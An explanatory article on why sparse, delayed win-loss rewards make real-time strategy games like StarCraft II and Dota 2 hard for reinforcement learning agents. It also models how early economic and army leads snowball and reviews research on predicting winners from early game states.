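# Sparse and delayed rewards in real-time strategy games, and why early decisions snowball

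## What does a real-time strategy game ask of a learning agent, and when is it rewarded?

In real-time strategy (RTS) games, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight, all at the same time and without taking turns. StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, and its successor StarCraft II are among the best known. Both have served for years as test beds for artificial intelligence, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. These games are difficult for such an agent because a player's early choices, such as how many workers to build, compound over the rest of the game, but the winner is known only at the end. An agent that learns from the result alone has to work out how much each earlier decision contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which *A Survey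 of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces back to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, plays the full one-against-one game of StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it reached the game's top league with all three playable races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, and its designers kept using human data to guide the reinforcement learning that followed.

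OpenAI's system OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that it beat the reigning world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, a figure that counts a game as won if the opponents abandoned it. According to OpenAI's 2018 announcement, it started from random play and used no human games, although its designers added rewards for things other than winning, scripted its purchases and allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

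Dota 2 is loosely related to StarCraft, but its players train no workers and build no base. Each player controls a single "hero", who collects gold, largely by killing computer-controlled creatures, and spends it on equipment. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base.

### One game of StarCraft II

In *StarCraft II*, two players start at different points of a map, each with a small base and a few workers. Each player controls one of three races, the human Terrans, the Zerg or the Protoss, which have different units and buildings. Terran workers travel to a nearby mineral field, spend some time gathering, carry a load back to base and set off again. Blizzard, the game's publisher, calls efficient collection the first and most important step in building an army in its game guide. Workers also collect vespene gas, which the more advanced units and upgrades require.

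The player now has to spend, and resources spent on one thing are unavailable for another. More workers mean more income later. Supply depots raise the cap on how many units the player can have at once, up to a maximum of 200, as PC Gamer's *Starcraft II Glossary* explains. Barracks turn minerals into marines, the basic infantry. Other buildings unlock stronger units or upgrades, so the buildings chosen early determine which weapons the player will have several minutes later. The player can also build a second base beside another mineral field.

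A build order is the sequence in which a player makes these first buildings and units. Churchill's university lecture slides on the original StarCraft give a simple example: train workers until there are nine, build a supply depot, continue to twelve workers, build two barracks, then keep producing marines and attack with twelve. The numbers are specific to that game, but the general sequence also applies to its sequel. Players memorise build orders much as chess players memorise openings.

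Meanwhile the opponent is doing the same thing out of sight, because a "fog of war" hides every part of the map that the player's own units cannot see. The player has to send a unit to find out the enemy's plan. A worker sent to scout gathers nothing while it crosses the map, but a player who doesn't scout may learn of an early attack only when it arrives.

A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, but many players concede before that happens. Tespa, a college esports organisation, notes in its viewer's guide that losing a base's worth of workers late in the game can put a player so far behind in army production that they forfeit immediately.

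### How many decisions a game contains

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced the interface through which most learning agents play *StarCraft II*. At the speed they call "fast", the game updates 22.4 times a second, and their agents acted once every 8 updates (or frames). AlphaStar chooses when to look and act next, on average 370 milliseconds later, which is nearly the same rate. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame of *Dota 2*, which runs at 30 frames a second.

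| Agent | Game length | Frames | Acts every | Decisions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II agents of 2017 | 10 minutes | 13,440 | 8 frames | 1,680 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 10 minutes | 13,440 | 370 ms on average | about 1,620 |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 45 minutes | 81,000 | 4 frames | about 20,000 |

For comparison, Berner and colleagues put a typical chess game at 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. StarCraft II games typically last ten minutes, but they can run from a few minutes to an hour. At the 2017 rate, an agent would make about 10,000 decisions in an hour-long game.

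At each step, the agent picks an order, the units to carry it out and a place on the map. AlphaStar's version of this scheme allows roughly 10<sup>26</sup> combinations. Most of the choices hardly matter. In 800,000 human games that Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues analysed, the most common action, at 43%, was moving the camera. AlphaStar's designers define a build order as the first 20 buildings and units, so the opening takes up only about one decision in eighty.

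### The reward, and the terms that describe learning from it

The simplest reward for such a game is the win-loss reward, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and zero at every earlier step. In the ten-minute game above, the agent gets no reward for its first 1,679 decisions and receives the win-loss reward only after the last.

The agent's rule of behaviour is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In these systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters so that the agent collects more reward. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment $t$ to the end of the game:

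$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a win 1,680 decisions away adds only 0.19 to the return. AlphaStar used no discount ($\gamma = 1$) to make the return match the goal of winning. The return is then the same at every decision in a game, so if the agent wins, even its blunders have a return of +1.

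A single return says little about a position, so the agent also learns a value function, $v(s)$, a prediction of the return from situation $s$. For the undiscounted win-loss reward, leaving draws aside, this is a winning chance on a different scale. A position that the agent wins 60% of the time has value $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Write $q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in that position and following the policy from then on. The advantage of the action is the difference:

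$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

Suppose that ordering one more worker lifts the winning chance from 60% to 61%. Then $q$ is 0.22 and the advantage is 0.02.

A policy gradient method uses these quantities to change the policy. After a game it takes each action the agent chose and shifts the network's parameters in the direction

$$(G_t - v(s_t))\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The first factor sets the size and sign of the push, and the second is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. From the position worth 0.2, a win gives a push of +0.8 and a loss a push of −1.2. An action of average quality wins 60% of the time, so its pushes cancel out: $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0$. The extra worker wins 61% of the time, so its pushes average $0.61 \times 0.8 - 0.39 \times 1.2 = 0.02$, which is its advantage. The method therefore favours the better action, but only through a very small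 average of large pushes in both directions. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) writes that an end signal becomes less reliable as more steps separate it from the action. He presents learned values as a way to get a steadier signal from fewer samples.

The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play it trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving, because strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while A loses to C. To avoid this, AlphaStar trained against a large and varied "league" of past and specialised agents.

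### Sparse, delayed, noisy, or out of reach

The word "sparse," often used to describe the win-loss reward, tends to cover four different difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. The full game of StarCraft II is an extreme case, with one informative reward in 1,680 steps. Sparsity can be harmless when the other difficulties are absent. MoveToBeacon, a small practice task in the 2017 paper, gives the agent a single marine and +1 each time the marine reaches a marked spot. A random policy got there about once per episode, so at first the reward is zero at nearly every step. But each reward comes only a short walk after the click that earned it, and nothing random happens in between. The learning agents averaged 25 or 26 beacons, compared with 28 for a Grandmaster-level human.

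Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature confuses sparse with delayed rewards. They use a stricter definition of sparsity, reserving the term for problems in which actions seldom influence the outcome. They measure this influence by how much knowing the action changes the probabilities of the possible returns. By that measure, a camera movement has almost no influence and the choice of opening may have a lot, though neither earns an immediate reward.

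A delayed reward arrives long after the decisions that caused it. In StarCraft, a worker ordered in the first minute gathers some of the minerals for an army that fights in the eighth, about 1,200 decisions later. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of delay. In the first, an early action leads to reward only if the right actions follow, as when an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. The StarCraft worker is an example, because its minerals are worthless unless the player spends them well. In the second, the early action has already decided the outcome, and later actions don't affect it. A player who loses nearly all their workers in the third minute and plays on for another ten is close to this case.

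Rewards can be delayed even when they are not sparse. In another practice task, CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent earns reward throughout for everything its workers bring home, but building an extra worker uses minerals now and raises income only later. Of the agents that Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained, only the best one of a single design learned to build extra workers. This result doesn't show whether the other agents rarely tried this or tried it and failed to connect it with the later income.

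The reward is noisy, meaning that the same decision in the same position can lead to different results. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so most of the noise comes from the opponent's hidden choices and from the thousands of other actions the agent samples from its own policy during the game. Building the extra worker raises the chance of winning to 61%, but the agent still loses about 39 of every 100 games in which it does so.

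A clear example of noise as the only difficulty comes from outside StarCraft. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of small test problems that each isolate one or two difficulties. In one, an agent chooses among levers that give fixed rewards from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Every lever is available from the start and gives its reward at once, so the problem is trivial until the experimenters add random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of up to 10. At a standard deviation of 10, the agent would need about 20,000 pulls of each of the two best levers before the gap between them even equalled the typical error in its estimate of that gap, but the test allows only 10,000 pulls in total.

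The remaining difficulty is exploration. The agent may never reach the reward, which leaves no credit to assign. In the practice task BuildMarines, the agent has to build workers, supply depots and barracks in a workable order before it can train a marine. A random policy averaged less than one marine per episode, while the Grandmaster averaged 133, even though the designers had removed every action the task does not need. A random policy is far less likely to destroy an entire enemy base than to train a marine, and agents that learned from the win-loss reward alone in 2017 never won a full game.

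Osband and colleagues isolate this difficulty with a grid they call "deep sea". The agent descends one row per step and earns the main reward only if it moves right every time, so random play succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$ on a grid of $N$ rows. With 20 rows, that is about one attempt in a million. The reward is free of noise and at most 50 steps away, so delay plays a minor part. Each step to the right also carries a small penalty, so an agent that follows immediate rewards learns to avoid moving right.

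Exploration can remain hard even for an agent that wins regularly. AlphaStar's designers describe a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. It does worse in any game where it builds aircraft, because it handles them clumsily, and it is very unlikely to take by chance the thousands of well-judged actions that would show what aircraft can do. The agent is therefore rewarded often but never finds the better strategy.

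Pignatelli and colleagues suggest a way to tell credit assignment from the other difficulties. If the agent's experience already contains enough successful attempts, exploration is sufficient, and any remaining failure lies in credit assignment. They write that the number of successes needed is an open question. AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players after imitation alone, so its experience was full of competent games before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI Five's heroes, by contrast, walked aimlessly around the map in their first games, and its designers rewarded it for gold and kills long before it could win deliberately.

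## Why does an early advantage grow?

Most of the early growth in a game of StarCraft II comes from workers gathering minerals, which buy more workers. A worker costs 50 minerals, uses one unit of supply and takes 17 seconds to train, according to Altered Gamer's *terran scv guide*. These are seconds on the game's original clock, which runs 1.4 times as fast as a real one at the speed players normally use, so the real wait is about 12 seconds. PiousFlea (2010), in *scientifically measuring mining speed*, a post on the player forum Team Liquid, found that each worker gathers 39 to 45 minerals per minute of that clock, or about one per real second, as long as no more than two workers share a mineral patch.

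A worker therefore earns back its price after 51 seconds of mining, which is 63 seconds after the player orders it. The time is nearly the same in the original StarCraft, where *Towards a good StarCraft bot*, a forum series on programming a computer player, puts it at 15 seconds of training plus 50 of mining. A worker ordered at the start of a ten-minute game can bring in about 576 minerals, more than eleven times its price. One ordered in the last minute brings in less than its price.

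### The best time to stop investing

A simple model shows when a player should stop buying workers and start buying an army. Let $x$ be the mineral cost of the economy, and let $r$ be the income per second from each of those minerals, so the payback time is $1/r$. Suppose that a single battle at time $T$ decides the game, and that the player can spend income only on more economy or more army.

One mineral spent on the army at time $t$ adds one mineral's worth of army. One mineral spent on workers earns $r$ per second until the battle, which makes $r(T-t)$ minerals in all, and these can go into the army as they arrive. Workers are the better purchase as long as

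$$r(T-t) > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad t < T - \frac{1}{r}$$

Early in the game, the player can also reinvest what new workers earn, which makes building them even more worthwhile. The best plan is therefore to spend everything on the economy until one payback time before the battle, and everything on the army after that.

To find the size of the army, let $s$ be the moment of the switch. Until then the economy grows at the rate $dx/dt = rx$, so from a starting size $x_0$ it reaches $x_0e^{rs}$. It then stays at that size and pays for army units during the remaining $T-s$ seconds:

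$$A(s) = r(T-s)\,x_0e^{rs}$$

The derivative of $A$ is $r x_0e^{rs}\,[\,r(T-s)-1\,]$, which is zero at $s = T - 1/r$. Putting that moment back into the formula gives the largest possible army:

$$A_{\max} = x_0e^{rT-1}$$

With a payback time of one minute and a battle at minute five, this comes to about 55 times $x_0$, compared with 5 times $x_0$ for a player who bought army units from the start.

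*Cookie Clicker* (2018) finds the same pattern in a much simpler game, in which the player collects cookies and spends them on items that produce cookies faster. The paper treats the game as a problem of discrete investments, where the goal is to reach a given number of cookies as soon as possible. The best plan is to buy items for a while, then stop buying and wait. When two items are for sale and the target is large enough, the best plan starts with the less efficient item and later switches to the one that yields more per cookie spent. StarCraft players similarly move from buying single workers to building whole new bases, but they also face attacks from an opponent.

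The BuildMarines practice task comes even closer, because it has a fixed time limit and no enemy. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it because the agent has few actions to choose from but still has to balance gathering against production. In a full game the player doesn't know $T$, and programs that plan build orders also have to follow the order in which buildings unlock one another.

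A new base takes longer to earn back its cost than a single worker does. In *roi on expansions*, a Team Liquid discussion from 2018, one player counted 400 minerals for the base, 800 for sixteen workers and 100 for supply. The workers mine about 16 minerals a second, so they earn back the total of 1,300 in 81 seconds if they all start at once. If the base trains them one at a time, it takes about 192 seconds. The estimate leaves out the base's build time, which is more than a minute.

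The effect of a delay can be calculated from these payback times. If a player wastes the income of the first 30 seconds, for instance by leaving the workers idle, growth starts 30 seconds late and the final army is $e^{-30r}$ times the size it would have been. A player who instead saves the income and invests it all at second 30 loses much less.

| Payback time $1/r$ | Loss of final army if the income is wasted | Loss if the player saves it and invests it 30 seconds late |
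|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 39% | 9% |
| 81 seconds | 31% | 5% |
| 192 seconds | 14% | 1% |

The actual loss from forgetting to train workers usually falls between the two columns, because a Terran or Protoss base trains one worker at a time and can't catch up all at once.

These percentages don't depend on $T$. A player who is 31% behind for a battle at minute five would also be 31% behind for a battle at minute ten, because two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio. The gap in minerals widens, but it takes a fight to increase the relative lead.

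### Why a slightly larger army can win by a wide margin

The standard model of attrition comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who worked on it during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it for aimed fire, where every unit can pick a target and shoot. Each army then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. For armies $A$ and $B$ made up of equal units,

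$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -kB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -kA$$

where $k$ is the number of enemies that one unit kills per second. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $A\,dA = B\,dB$, and integrating both sides gives

$$A^2 - B^2 = \text{constant}$$

Under Lanchester's square law, if two armies have identical units, the difference between the squares of their sizes stays constant as they fight. If 10 marines fight 8, this difference is $100 - 64 = 36$. When the smaller army reaches zero, the larger has $\sqrt{36} = 6$ marines left, so it has lost 4 and killed 8.

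*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives a full solution for the size of each army over time. Say ten marines fight eight, and each marine kills an enemy every ten seconds. After five seconds the armies are down to about 7.1 and 3.8, so a lead of 25% has become one of nearly 90%. After ten seconds they are down to 6.0 and 0.6, and a second later the fight is over. Each marine lost reduces its side's fire, so more enemies survive to shoot back and that side's next loss comes sooner than it otherwise would.

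The square law magnifies small economic leads. In the mildest "wasted" case in the table, one army is 14% smaller than the other. If they fight until the smaller army is wiped out, the larger one keeps 52% of its units. Even with the 5% deficit, the winner keeps about a third of its army and can use it to attack the loser's workers.

When the units differ in quality, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. In MacKay's example, an army fights one with half as many units, each three times as effective. The larger army wins, and half of it survives. The smaller army would need units four times as effective to draw.

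The law assumes that every unit can fire at once, which often isn't true in StarCraft. Melee units have to reach an enemy to hit it, so in a crowded fight many of them wait behind the front line. In the limiting case, the battle becomes a series of duels and equal units trade one for one. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), a study of the Battle of Kursk, describes this as the linear law, a model of combat under "ancient conditions". Under this law, a force of ten that fights eight equal units has 2 survivors instead of 6.

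Splash damage, which hits everything within an area, also weakens the advantage of numbers. A shell hits more units in a dense crowd than in a small group, so each army's losses grow with its own size as well as the enemy's. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns a linear law to indirect fire in this kind of situation, under which 10 units against 8 again leaves 2 survivors.

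A choke point, a narrow passage such as the ramp up to a base, can cancel a lead. Suppose 10 attackers climb a ramp on which only 4 can fire at a time, while 8 defenders at the top can all fire. When 4 attackers are left, 4 defenders are left too, so the rest of the fight is even and both sides die. If only 3 attackers can fire at a time, the defenders win with between 3 and 4 units left.

Programs that play these games use compromises between the two laws. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) builds on the square law for StarCraft and adds rules for armies of mixed units, so a program can predict how long a fight will last and which units will survive. *Online Reinforcement Learning-Based Dynamic Adaptive Evaluation Function for Real-Time Strategy Tasks* (2025) studies a simpler game and includes a score that multiplies the total value of a player's units by their number to the power 0.7.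 For an army of identical units, that score grows as their number to the power 1.7, which is closer to the square law than to the linear one.

### Technology, map control and information

Early leads also grow through technology. An upgrade has a fixed price and improves every unit of a given type, so the player with more units gets more from the same purchase. Since a 2026 patch, the first level of the Zerg armour upgrade has cost 100 minerals and 100 gas, whether the player has twenty units or a hundred (Blizzard, *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*). By the square law, an upgrade that raises damage by 10% is worth roughly 5% more units, and one that raises both damage and staying power by 10% is worth roughly 10% more.

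A stronger army also lets a player use the map more freely. Rich mineral fields yield 7 minerals per trip instead of 5, but in *Game Guide*, Blizzard's introduction to the game, Nebu warns that they tend to lie in exposed places. The player with the larger army can risk mining there and earn 40% more per trip.

Map control also lets a player fight the enemy's army while it is divided. Ten marines that fight eight enemy marines at once have six left, but if they fight the eight as two groups of four, one after the other, they have about eight left.

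Information affects how much a player dares to invest in the economy. Zerg players make both workers and fighting units from the same larvae, so every larva is a choice between economy and army. Nebu advises them to look for moments when they can make many workers at once without falling behind in army size. A player who can see whether the enemy army has left its base will find more of those moments than one who has to guess.

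### What stops the growth

Taken literally, the growth model gives impossible results. With a payback time of one minute and a battle at minute five, twelve workers worth 600 minerals should grow into an army worth about 33,000 minerals, or 655 marines. Each marine uses one supply and the cap is 200, so a player can have at most 200 marines.

Production capacity is the first limit on growth. A base that trains workers without a break spends about 4 minerals a second, which four or five workers can earn. A player who starts with twelve can pay for far more workers than one base can train. With one base, the number of workers grows by about five a minute, linearly instead of exponentially. To grow faster, the player has to build more bases, so a new base is the main investment decision in the opening.

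In these conditions, a 30-second pause in worker production leaves the player about two and a half workers behind from then on. Over the next four minutes, the player loses roughly 590 minerals of income but saves the 125 that the workers would have cost. The net loss would pay for nine marines.

The same limit applies to armies. A barracks costs 150 minerals and turns 50 minerals into a marine every 18 seconds, so it can spend only about 2.8 minerals a second. Spending each extra mineral per second of income on marines therefore requires about 54 minerals' worth of barracks. That roughly doubles the real cost of a worker, so the last worker worth buying comes about two minutes before the battle instead of about one. A lack of supply can also halt unit production, which Blizzard warns in its guide to the original StarCraft "can make a huge difference", especially at the beginning.

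The next limit is saturation, because only one worker can mine a patch at a time. On a typical base with 8 patches, PiousFlea measured 672 minerals per game minute with 16 workers and 816 with 24. Workers beyond the twenty-fourth add nothing. The seventeenth to twenty-fourth workers therefore bring in 18 each instead of 42, as the forum post *lotv economy worker pairing* also notes. Each of these eight workers needs about two minutes of mining to earn back its price.

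Players respond by expanding, often by rule of thumb. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) describes an agent that plays a text version of StarCraft II using written expert rules. Under these rules, it should have two bases once it has more than 16 workers, three after 32 and four after 48.

Mineral patches also run out. A base held 10,800 minerals before the 2026 patch, by the figures in Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes*, and 16 workers would empty it in about eleven and a half minutes.

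Workers and army units share a supply cap of 200, so a player with 70 workers has room for 130 supply of army, whatever their income. Once both players reach the cap, extra income can't make an army larger, but it can still replace losses faster, which matters in a long series of fights.

Blizzard recently cut each player's starting workers from 12 to 8, saying it wanted players to "remain competitive on one to three bases for longer". A single base takes about 48 seconds to train the four missing workers. In the growth model, a smaller $x_0$ makes both armies smaller but doesn't change the best switching time, $T - 1/r$. Kicevski (2026), in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*, reports that the change arrived in late May and that by 1 October a patch undoing most of it was on the public test server.

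### How a rush changes the best plan

A rush is an early attack by a player who gives up later growth for an army now. The threat of a rush shortens the defender's planning horizon. If the payback time is again one minute, a player who expects the decisive battle at minute five should invest until minute four. If the enemy attacks at minute three, that player has no army, while the attacker, who stopped investing at minute two, has one worth 7.4 times $x_0$.

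A defender who knows that the attack is coming can wait until after minute two, when the attacker switches, because defending is easier than attacking. The defender's reinforcements arrive sooner because they are produced nearby, and the attackers may have to come up a ramp. Terran workers can also repair bunkers under fire, which Nebu describes as a way to hold off aggressive pushes.

If these advantages let 8 defenders stop 10 attackers, as on the ramp with room for four, the defender needs an army worth only 5.9 times $x_0$ and can keep investing until about 2:32. By then the defender's economy is 70% larger than the attacker's. A modest defensive advantage allows this much growth because the army formula is nearly flat around its maximum, so delaying the switch by half a minute shrinks the army only slightly but adds a lot to the economy. A failed rush leaves the attacker with a small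 economy and no army. The exponential model exaggerates the gap, since a single base can't grow that fast, but the defender still comes out ahead.

The defender falls behind if the attack never comes. A player who builds this army, returns to investing at minute three and switches again at minute four has an army worth about 40 times $x_0$ at minute five, compared with 55 times for an opponent who invested without interruption. So a rush beats uninterrupted investment, early defence beats the rush, and uninterrupted investment beats early defence. No switching time is best against all three, which is why players scout. For the same reason, an agent can't learn the value of an opening without reference to the opponents it will meet.

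### Advantages that compound, persist or fade

Only some early advantages grow, and a second base is the clearest example. Once it has earned back the 1,300 minerals spent on it, its income can pay for a third base, and so on until the player runs out of safe places to expand or reaches the supply cap. The advantage grows only if the player keeps spending the income on growth and the base survives.

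Other advantages stay about the same size. Terran players can fly a command centre to a field of rich minerals. *floating to the gold base*, a calculation on Team Liquid, found that on one map this put the player 200 minerals ahead by 6:17 on the game clock. When the field ran out at 13:58, the lead was 227. On another map, Foxtrot Labs, the player ended 82 minerals ahead from the nearer starting position and 277 behind from the farther one. The calculation counts only minerals gathered, and a player who invested the first 200 in growth could make the advantage compound.

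An early advantage in army units usually fades if the player doesn't use it. Suppose one player trains two extra marines and attacks when the armies are 4 against 2. By the square law, the larger army wins with 87% of its units left. If the player waits until the armies are 52 against 50, the larger army wins with only 27% left.

The same marines can produce a lasting advantage if they attack the enemy's workers early. Nebu points out that workers who flee also stop mining, so a raid reduces the enemy's income even if it kills none of them. If it kills five, a player with one base needs a minute to replace them. The attacker trains five more workers in that minute and stays five ahead until the mineral patches are saturated.

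## How soon can the winner be predicted, and how much do early leads decide?

Programs trained on recorded games can't predict the winner of a StarCraft II game within the first few minutes, even though a worker ordered in the first minute brings in many times the minerals spent on it. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues trained a neural network on 800,000 human games to predict who would win. Before minute two it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. By minute 15 it was right 65% of the time, and its accuracy averaged 64% across moments from all stages of the games.

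The network judged each position from a single frame, so it had no record of what had happened earlier. It also saw only what one of the two players could see, so its prediction didn't account for units the opponent had secretly built to beat that player's army. Vinyals and colleagues note that even professional commentators, who see the whole map, often pick the wrong player.

### Better predictors

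Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues (2024), in *Carefully Structured Compression*, trained a stronger predictor on ranked games from the general public and on tournament games. Their network combines the minimap, a small overview of the whole map, with running totals such as the minerals a player has collected. At minute 15 it picked the winner this often:

| Games | One player's view | Both players' views |
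|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| Tournament | 69.4% | 80.6% |

The difference between the columns, 6 points in ranked games and 11 in tournaments, roughly shows how much the fog of war hides. A simpler model given one player's totals and no map reached 74.0% in ranked games, so those totals contain most of the usable information.

Accuracy at a fixed minute can mislead, because the winner is much easier to predict when a game is about to end. Accuracy at minute 15 therefore depends on how many games finish around then. To avoid this, Ferenczi and colleagues also measure accuracy against the share of the game that has passed. But that share is known only after the game ends, so an agent in the middle of a game can't tell which accuracy figure applies.

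A model's inputs can also include information available only in hindsight. In *SC2EGSet*, Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) predicted the winners of professional games from economic figures alone. With figures averaged over the whole game, their models were right 81–85% of the time using one player's data and 89–91% using both players' data. But those averages include the minerals each side lost and destroyed in battle, up to the end of the game.

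When the models instead received one player's figures every seven seconds, accuracy levelled off at about 550 seconds. Białecki and colleagues suggest that the size, make-up and use of the armies matter more from then on. The plateau may also arise because the sample contains only games of at least nine minutes (540 seconds), so the shortest games start to drop out of the data just as it begins.

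Dota 2 shows a similar pattern. *Win Prediction in Esports* (2017) reports that predictions improve as a match goes on but are worse throughout for matches that last longer. In *Real-time eSports Match Result Prediction* (2017), the accuracy of predictions made only from information available before the match, such as the choice of heroes, falls below 65% for matches longer than 55 minutes. One likely reason longer matches are harder to predict is that a match runs long when neither team has pulled far ahead.

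### Why growing leads don't make the opening predictable

*Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data* (2023) points out that even an optimal model can't always be right, because a position leaves the outcome uncertain. The best it can do is pick the player more likely to win. If, at minute two, one player in every game has a 53% chance of winning, an optimal model will be right 53% of the time. The lead may be real and may go on to grow, but so far it has raised that player's chance of winning by only three percentage points, from 50%.

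Ranked matchmaking pairs players with similar ratings, so neither begins as a clear favourite. Without such pairing, the winner can be fairly predictable before the game begins. At the world championship of League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2, the teams' regional leagues alone are enough to predict the winner in 67.8% of games, according to *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (2026). The 2017 StarCraft network was slightly less accurate than that when given 15 minutes of play.

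Early differences are also small and hard to see. The 30-second pause in worker production described earlier leaves a player about two and a half workers behind, so at minute two they have roughly 19 or 20 workers to their opponent's 22. A predictor given only that player's view doesn't have the opponent's count, so it can't detect the gap.

A team can still lose after taking a lead. Dot Esports, a news site, reports that the professional League of Legends teams Cloud9 and Samsung Blue each lost after leading by more than 3,000 gold. *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch* (2024) fits a model of such games to professional matches, including 7,046 from League of Legends. In the model, wealth affects who wins each large team fight, and the result affects how much each team earns next, so an early advantage tends to grow. But the chance that a fight ends the game also rises with time, so a team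 that has been behind for half an hour can win the match in one late fight.

### A lead is also a sign of the stronger player

Statistics on leads and wins can't show by themselves how much the leads matter. Suppose that in every game one player is stronger, takes the early lead 70% of the time and wins 70% of the time. Suppose also that the lead has no effect, so that the two events are independent. The player with the early lead will still win 58% of games:

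$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Treating this figure as the effect of the lead would attribute to the lead eight percentage points that come entirely from skill. If the players are closer in skill, so that the stronger one takes the lead in only 55% of games and wins only 55%, the figure falls to 50.5%. Good matchmaking therefore removes most of this error, but tournament statistics can contain a lot of it.

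Unequal skill produces some early leads. *CHAMP* (2026) reports a 30-day test of a new matchmaking system in a team battle game with tens of millions of players. Compared with the existing system, the rate of matches with a very lopsided kill count at minute five fell by 9.0% in one mode and by 9.6% in a mode for top players. The rate of matches with a very large gold gap at minute 15 fell by 3.5% and 3.8%. The new system changed only who played whom, so some of the lopsided openings must have come from poor matches. It is unclear how many of the rest did, since the new system doesn't match players perfectly either.

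Leads also look more decisive when players give up, because a team that quits can't come back. Of the 7,215 public games that OpenAI Five won, opponents abandoned 3,140. Berner and colleagues note that some left straight after a bad hero draft, before the match had begun.

The opposite error can make a worker lead look less valuable than it is. A StarCraft player may have fewer workers at minute three because they chose to rush. If the rush succeeds, the data include a win by the player with fewer workers.

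### Experiments that would isolate the effect

The simplest such experiment is a handicap match. Two copies of the same program play each other, and a coin toss decides which starts with two extra workers. Because the copies are equally skilled, any wins beyond 50% for the side with the extra workers come from that advantage. In 1,600 games, the typical error in the win rate would be 1.25 points, so the experiment could detect an effect of about three points.

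StarCraft II already has opponents with a handicap of this kind. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three strongest of its ten built-in computer players get extra resources or see parts of the map that should be hidden. Their own agents played only the easiest level, so their results don't show how much the extra resources help. The built-in players also follow fixed rules, and one that never attacks early would gain little from an early army.

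A researcher could also replay the game from one saved position. Two fixed programs would play on from minute five 400 times, then another 400 times with two workers removed from one side. The difference in that side's win rate, give or take about 3.5 percentage points, is the effect of those workers in that position. Repeating this for many positions would show when a lead matters most.

In *Discovering the effect of hero choice*, a bachelor's thesis on Dota 2, Toksoy (2022) imagines the same teams playing the same match twice with one hero changed. Toksoy says this experiment wouldn't work, partly because the players would remember the first match.

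Toksoy instead corrected statistically for skill and other differences between teams in 10,100 past matches. Choosing Pudge, the game's most popular hero, lowered the chance of winning by an estimated 0.28 points. *Estimating the effect of 'diverse' team compositions on Dota 2 game outcomes* (Goedhart, 2022) made a similar correction to test whether teams with a wider variety of heroes win more often. For five of six measures of variety, correcting for skill changed the estimate by a point or less. Goedhart suggests that matchmaking had already evened out most of the skill differences. But the study covered only 397 matches, and its largest estimate, a gain of 7.7 points with a typical error of 4.5, could be due to chance.

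Game updates offer another way to separate causal effects from player skill, because they strengthen or weaken a character for everyone at once. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (2021) uses League of Legends updates to estimate effects on kills and winning, and finds that these effects vary widely between groups of players.

None of these studies gave a randomly chosen side more gold or workers and counted how often it won. OpenAI Five's training came close to this design, but it randomized heroes instead of gold or workers. In most games the same policy played both sides, so if one set of heroes won more often in those games, a difference in skill could not be the reason.

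### OpenAI Five's draft and its early style

Before a normal Dota 2 match, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five never trained for this draft. Its designers applied a part of the network that predicted the chance of winning to the first few frames of a game, when the heroes are the main thing that varies. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, few enough to calculate a prediction for each in advance. At each turn, a drafting program then chose the hero that led to the best predicted result if the opponents replied as well as they could.

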